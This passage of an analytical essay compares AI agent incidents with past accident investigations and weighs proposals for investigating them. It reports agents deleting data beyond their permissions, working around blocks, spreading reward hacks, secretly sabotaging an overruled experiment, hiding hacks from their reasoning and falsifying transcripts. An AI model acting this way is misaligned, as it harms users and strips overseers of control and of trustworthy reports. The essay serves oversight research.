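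Similar cases are easy to find. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases, including 242 in which the agent led the work. In 54 of those 242, people saw the problem but had no real chance to stop it. In 28, permission given for one purpose stretched to cover another, and in 17 an attempt to stop the agent or take over from it failed. These figures cover only publicly reported incidents, so they can't show how common each failure is.

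One case closely resembles a failure of supervisory control. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed a second person's approval, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip that step. It deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service, and customers in mainland China lost that service for about 13 hours. In another case, a director at Meta repeatedly messaged an agent from her phone to stop it from deleting her email. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

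Knight's staff did not know who could order a disconnection. Organisations that use AI agents also need to settle who can order an agent disconnected, and what each agent's passwords and tokens allow it to start.

### A missing category and a misread situation

Uber's software and Patriot each sorted what they detected into a fixed list of categories, and both put an object in the wrong category. A language model has no such list and can describe what it detects as "a woman pushing a bicycle across a road", so the model itself doesn't have this cause of misclassification.

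The software that monitors an AI agent may have no suitable category for what the agent is doing, and investigators of future accidents may find this failure again. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code must either allow or block each action, and it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test.

Misreading a situation is a different failure, which language models share with people. The Vincennes crew understood what an airliner was but believed they were looking at a fighter. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, the agent knew the difference between a test system and a live one but assumed it was dealing with a test system. Abdelwahab similarly wrote that an agent works from an interpretation of its task and that this interpretation can drift.

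An agent can also have the right information and do harm anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. The researchers placed a fact about a person on one of the pages, and that fact made the requested action harmful. With DeepSeek models, when the task required that page, every run loaded it before the agent decided. Yet 39% to 87% of these runs, depending on the set-up, still ended in the harmful action.

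When the same kind of fact was in an email that the task did not require the agents to read, they almost never opened it. They opened it in nine runs and stopped in eight of those. Some of the harm therefore came from not looking, which better information could fix. But *SEAM* argues that agents often know of the harm and go ahead anyway, and a clearer warning would help less in those cases.

### Missing safeguards, old warnings and growing power

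Users of coding agents often switch off safeguards for convenience, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency brakes. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Sixty-two per cent of users had tried that mode or told the agent to stop asking about Bash commands, which control the computer directly. PocketOS had neither a delay on deletion nor a separate backup, and either would have made the loss much smaller.

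The evidence on ignored precursors is thinner. Crane listed earlier cases in which Cursor's agent had destroyed files. In one from December 2025, the user had told the agent not to run anything, and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. Crane also wrote that Railway's customers had for years asked for narrower tokens. He compiled this list after losing his data and while consulting lawyers, so he had reason to make the warnings look as clear as possible. The Kiro case supports him somewhat. According to Wang and colleagues, it was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review rules only afterwards.

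It is harder to judge whether failures caused by growth in power carry over. Someone can put a more capable model into an existing tool and leave the tool's permissions unchanged, which resembles Boeing raising the limit on MCAS. But the PocketOS token had its full powers from the start, and Kiro received its access along with the assignment, so in both cases people had overlooked power that was already there. A good test would need an accident in which the same permissions had been safe with an earlier model.

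### Working around a restriction

When an AI agent is blocked, it may look for another way to complete its task. MCAS could not look for another way to push the nose down once a crew had cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, and Knight's router would not have opened an account elsewhere if a limit had blocked its orders. In an example from inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it.

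METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases from 2026 and earlier in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five cases, the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it.

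The collection shows what kinds of behaviour occur but not how often. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, which METR picked as the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A company that publishes more about its failures will have more entries, so the list doesn't show whose agents are worst.

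Secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 records of real programming work. In the public part of that data, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. At the 1.8% rate, a programmer who ran ten sessions a day would receive a seriously overstated result about once every five or six working days.

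Difficult tasks seem to prompt this behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to have finished. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

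The older inquiries describe people who worked around restrictions, such as the Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings, but they hardly ever had to consider a machine that did so. A written rule is only one of several things that an agent weighs, as Crane concluded after losing his database. An automatic limit like the one Knight lacked is more dependable because it works even if the agent ignores the rule. But Knight's limit would have had to cover only one router with one job. A limit on an agent has to cover every account, token and service that the agent can reach, and PocketOS did not know what its own token could do.

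### Misconduct that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, and he registered his predictions and methods in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents to report a task they could not complete and not to use tricks to pass the test. He counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

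In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The figures below are all for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
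| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always marked as rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no mark, with the same warning | 20% |

Part of the effect seems to come from permission. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it, compared with four of 68 who weren't told this. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected, and the record also showed them a method that worked.

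The AI reviewer was the same model as the workers, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. The model could evidently recognise cheating when assigned to review work. This is encouraging for companies that use one agent to check another, provided they also keep rejected work away from other agents. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected work would help.

He then put one cheating agent into each of several networks of 256, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that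 had seen none. This effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites other research in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. He also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had the same kind of flaw. The results show that cheating can spread quickly among some agents, but not how often it starts in ordinary work. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after others had begun it, which suggests that something similar can happen outside an experiment.

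Nothing in the older cases is quite like this. The Vincennes crew spread a false report by word of mouth, but the people who repeated it believed it, whereas Vaid's agents had all read a rule against what they were doing. His most practical finding is that a warning worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and poorly afterwards.

### Faulty machines or disobedient staff?

A serious objection to learning about agents from accidents with older machines is that an agent chooses how to pursue a goal, which a Patriot battery did not do. An agent may therefore resemble a disobedient employee more than a faulty machine. If so, the better model is a misconduct inquiry, which examines what someone knew and intended.

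Experiments partly support the objection. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those runs, it interfered secretly and presented the work as normal. Only one of the other 11 models interfered secretly, and it did so once. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees the harm and proceeds.

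The researchers had deliberately searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour, and Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The experiment shows that a model can be knowingly defiant, but it gives little evidence of how often an investigator would encounter this.

People usually reply that the organisation's failures are the same whether or not an AI agent is involved. In *9 seconds*, mhsu2112, a former financial regulator, used AI models to draft an accident report on PocketOS in the style of the NTSB. The draft concluded that a person or an ordinary automated script with the same token could also have deleted the database. It relied on public sources, and one of the models that helped write it was a Claude model, as was the model under examination. But this conclusion depends only on how the token worked, and Crane and Railway agree that the token allowed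 the deletion.

Organisations already protect themselves against bad employees by limiting access, requiring a second signature and keeping logs, and the same measures contain a faulty machine. A hard block on orders as large as Citigroup's would have stopped a dishonest trader as well as a careless one.

The reply is convincing for safeguards of this kind but weaker for anything that relies on the agent's own account, such as its report that a task is finished or its explanation of what went wrong. A broken sensor gives the same reading no matter who looks at it, whereas Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often in what it took to be a private note. Discipline also works differently. A company can dismiss one disobedient employee, but every copy of a model has much the same tendencies, so the developer has to retrain or replace the model.

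For now, the agents in these cases seem mostly to be cutting corners on their assigned tasks rather than pursuing plans of their own. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. It mostly found agents trying to finish their tasks or to appear to have finished them.

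## What an investigation can establish and what access it needs

Anyone who investigates an accident already knows how it ended, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was to the people involved. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a story about a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of the participants who made the decision in advance chose to pay. Others read the same facts but also learned that the flood had come, and more than half of them judged the city negligent for not paying. Warning people about hindsight made no real difference.

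To limit hindsight bias, investigators can consult people who don't know how an incident ended. OpenAI concluded in August that its staff should have responded sooner to early signals. To test that conclusion, someone could mix the 27 June alert with ordinary ones and ask security staff outside OpenAI which ones justified stopping a run.

Investigators are also drawn to the last person who could have prevented the accident. In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the signal because he was texting. It listed the lack of positive train control, equipment that stops a train when the driver misses a signal, as a contributing factor. When it later investigated the Uber crash, it again listed the operator's phone use first.

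The board had been recommending such equipment since a collision in 1969. Weeks after Chatsworth, Congress ordered railways to install it by the end of 2015, but later postponed the deadline, and the railways did not finish until December 2020. Until then, the hazard remained wherever the equipment was not yet working. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve on one such stretch in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit, and eight people died.

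When an AI agent is involved in an accident, there may be no person who acted last, so people may be inclined to blame the machine. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, warned a congressional committee against this in December, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). He pointed out that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and started the runs. He was right, but those decisions do not explain what the agents did next, just as the open internet connection does not in Claude's case.

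### Cruise, October 2023: what the company left out

Investigators depend on somebody telling them what happened. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

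Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff at the meetings planned to play the whole video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging.

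Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report found poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. Two months later, however, in an agreement with prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

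The law firm and the prosecutors looked at partly different conduct, so their conclusions don't directly contradict each other. But the law firm, which was working for the company, was most lenient on the question where the company had most to lose. The omission also mattered for safety, because someone who saw only the first part of the video would have studied why the car could not avoid a person thrown in front of it. They would have missed that the car then drove off with the person underneath, which was the more useful failure to study.

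### Running the same agent again

An investigator with access to an AI model can run it through the same situation many times, which a crash investigator can't do with a flight crew. When Anthropic did this with Claude, Claude's decision to stop, which had looked reassuring, recurred in only about one in 18 replays.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a faithful rerun needs besides the model's exact version: its settings (including the random seed, a number that fixes the randomness in its answers), everything it had read, and the software that connected it to its tools. The outside world is harder to restore. The investigator would need to know what was in the shopping cart if the agent was buying something, or need a simulation of the company if the agent was breaking into one.

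Investigators also learn little about rare behaviour from reruns unless they do a great many. If a model behaves well in all of 150 reruns, its true rate of misbehaviour could plausibly be as high as 2% (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, about 400 of 20,000 agents would misbehave.

### Transcripts as evidence

An agent's transcript is the closest equivalent to a flight recorder, but the agent may be able to tamper with it. METR estimated that agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face attack, making the record show a different command from the one they ran. The falsifications it found were small trials and easy to spot, but METR acknowledged that a good enough forgery might be undetectable from the transcript.

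Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its virtual computer had reset. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them, and estimated from this that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The copy of the board dated from 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board much, but could not rule this out because it did not have the transcripts from those last days.

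Records that the agents and their developer don't control are a useful check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Such logs show what arrived at the victim's servers, but not why an agent sent it.

The volume of material is also a problem. Many of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts held several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript of only one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript were that short, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to read them all once.

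METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had some of the attackers. METR's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

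The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to check, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR saw no sign that the readers were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they were. A model from another developer would at least have been less likely to share the attacking agents' habits.

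### When the written reasoning leaves things out

Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did because the right remedy depends on the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that requires user approval for destructive commands should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter. An investigator who misjudges the reason will recommend a safeguard that is either too weak or needlessly expensive.

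But written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and training can make it less reliable. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, which by accident also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

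| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Use of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the features in the second row track the number of hacks, and that there were 100 hacks at the start. About 89 would appear in the reasoning and 11 would be hidden. By the end there would be 126 hacks, with about 80 in the reasoning and 46 hidden. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would conclude that hacks had fallen by a tenth, when the total had risen by a quarter and the number of hidden hacks had quadrupled.

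In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An investigator should therefore ask early whether the developer ever penalised a model's reasoning, even by mistake, because the transcript alone won't show it.

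Newer designs may leave less written reasoning for investigators to read. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

### Two proposals for what investigators need

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They sort the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how it handled them. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, Claude's training would be a system factor, the token's excessive permissions a contextual factor, and Claude's guess that the command would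 affect only the test copy a cognitive error. These labels don't imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

To find out which causes applied, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documents about the system and how it has changed, and details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. Logs may contain customers' private information, so a report might include only an edited version while the company keeps the full logs.

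Whether anyone can investigate an incident can depend on how long the company keeps its logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' records for 30 days by default, and it had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. It took about six months to discover the earliest of Claude's intrusions. Those intrusions happened in Anthropic's own tests, and it still had the records. If Claude had been working for a customer under the 30-day default, Anthropic would probably have deleted the transcript by then.

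Developers would have to do more under METR's proposal of July 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned fix would address those causes.

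Investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour under investigation disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to get basic facts out sooner.

### How the OpenAI investigation compares

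METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, the day after publishing that proposal, but on much narrower terms. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises and then invited the three investigators back twice, for six days in all.

The investigators had seven questions to answer, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs.

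| What the two proposals ask for | Which proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved | Both | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that ran about 95% of the agents |
| Full transcripts | Both | About 1,300, with written reasoning and small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | METR | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Evidence about training | Both | Outside the agreed questions |
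| Records from tools and infrastructure | Ezell and colleagues | No direct access, but OpenAI supplied some data on request |

The most serious gap was the lack of access to the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access was sensible after the model had broken into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could do what Anthropic did with Claude. The explanation of the agents' motives therefore relies on what they wrote at the time. OpenAI could have allowed supervised reruns inside a sealed system, which Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe cases.

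METR significantly revised its report after a return visit gave it more transcripts. At first it had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way is likely to contain too many attackers and too few agents that stayed out. On METR's third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

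METR took no fee, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and let METR directly quote no more than 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Under the NTSB's party system, by contrast, a manufacturer checks the facts but has no part in the analysis.

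The result is a detailed and largely credible account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It is much weaker evidence about why OpenAI's training produced such agents or whether they would do it again. METR's later agreement with Anthropic was longer and broader, which suggests that voluntary terms can improve.

### The law in December 2026

No US federal law specifically requires an AI company to report an incident like this one or to let anyone investigate it. The European Union and California already have reporting requirements, and New York's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

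| | What developers of the most advanced models must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly ones involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
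| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

None of these duties clearly covers a break-in that injured nobody. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but some of OpenAI's agents ran on a model that was already public.

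Reporting an incident is also different from investigating it. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code called for a root cause analysis without specifying how to do one or what information to use. The European Commission can at least demand documents and access to a model, and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. California's law gives the state no comparable power to examine the model.

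Several bills in Congress would add to this. Johnson describes an outline for a SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in November. It would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, including one with incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

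### Invitation, reporting duty or standing board

Voluntary access is quick. METR's investigators were at OpenAI nine days after the company learned that its agents were responsible, and they had staff who wanted to help. But an investigator who needs an invitation has to consider how a report will affect future invitations. METR wrote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

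A reporting duty is a small burden, and it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The duty did not make Cruise candid, but it gave the authorities a written statement to compare with the video. They could then punish Cruise for what it had left out. A company that left the same facts out of a voluntary blog post would run much less risk of punishment.

A standing AI board like the NTSB could compel evidence, choose its own questions and compare accidents across companies. It would have to rely on developers for much of its expertise, as the NTSB relies on manufacturers. The United States set up a weaker board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. That board blamed Microsoft's security culture for a serious 2023 break-in, but it could not subpoena evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

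The slowness of rulemaking is a fair objection to new rules, though it applies more to detailed technical rules than to an investigating board, whose powers to interview people and obtain records would not go out of date with a particular model. Johnson quotes Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman, who doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, because the technology will look entirely different by then. Burlison and Chilson would rather use existing law, such as the statutes against fraud and computer crime. But computer-crime law depends on whether somebody intended the unauthorised access, and in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break in.

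The harder objection is that compulsion or publicity will make companies search less carefully for problems. Anthropic found Claude's intrusions because it chose to search its own records, and a company that expects a penalty for every discovery has a reason not to search. Aviation deals with this by treating accidents and near misses differently. The NTSB investigates accidents whether or not the airline agrees, but US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. For lesser events, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, under which a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which may encourage candour. But the exemption also means other developers, who could be training their own agents on the same kind of broken task, may learn of an incident only through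 an anonymised annual summary.
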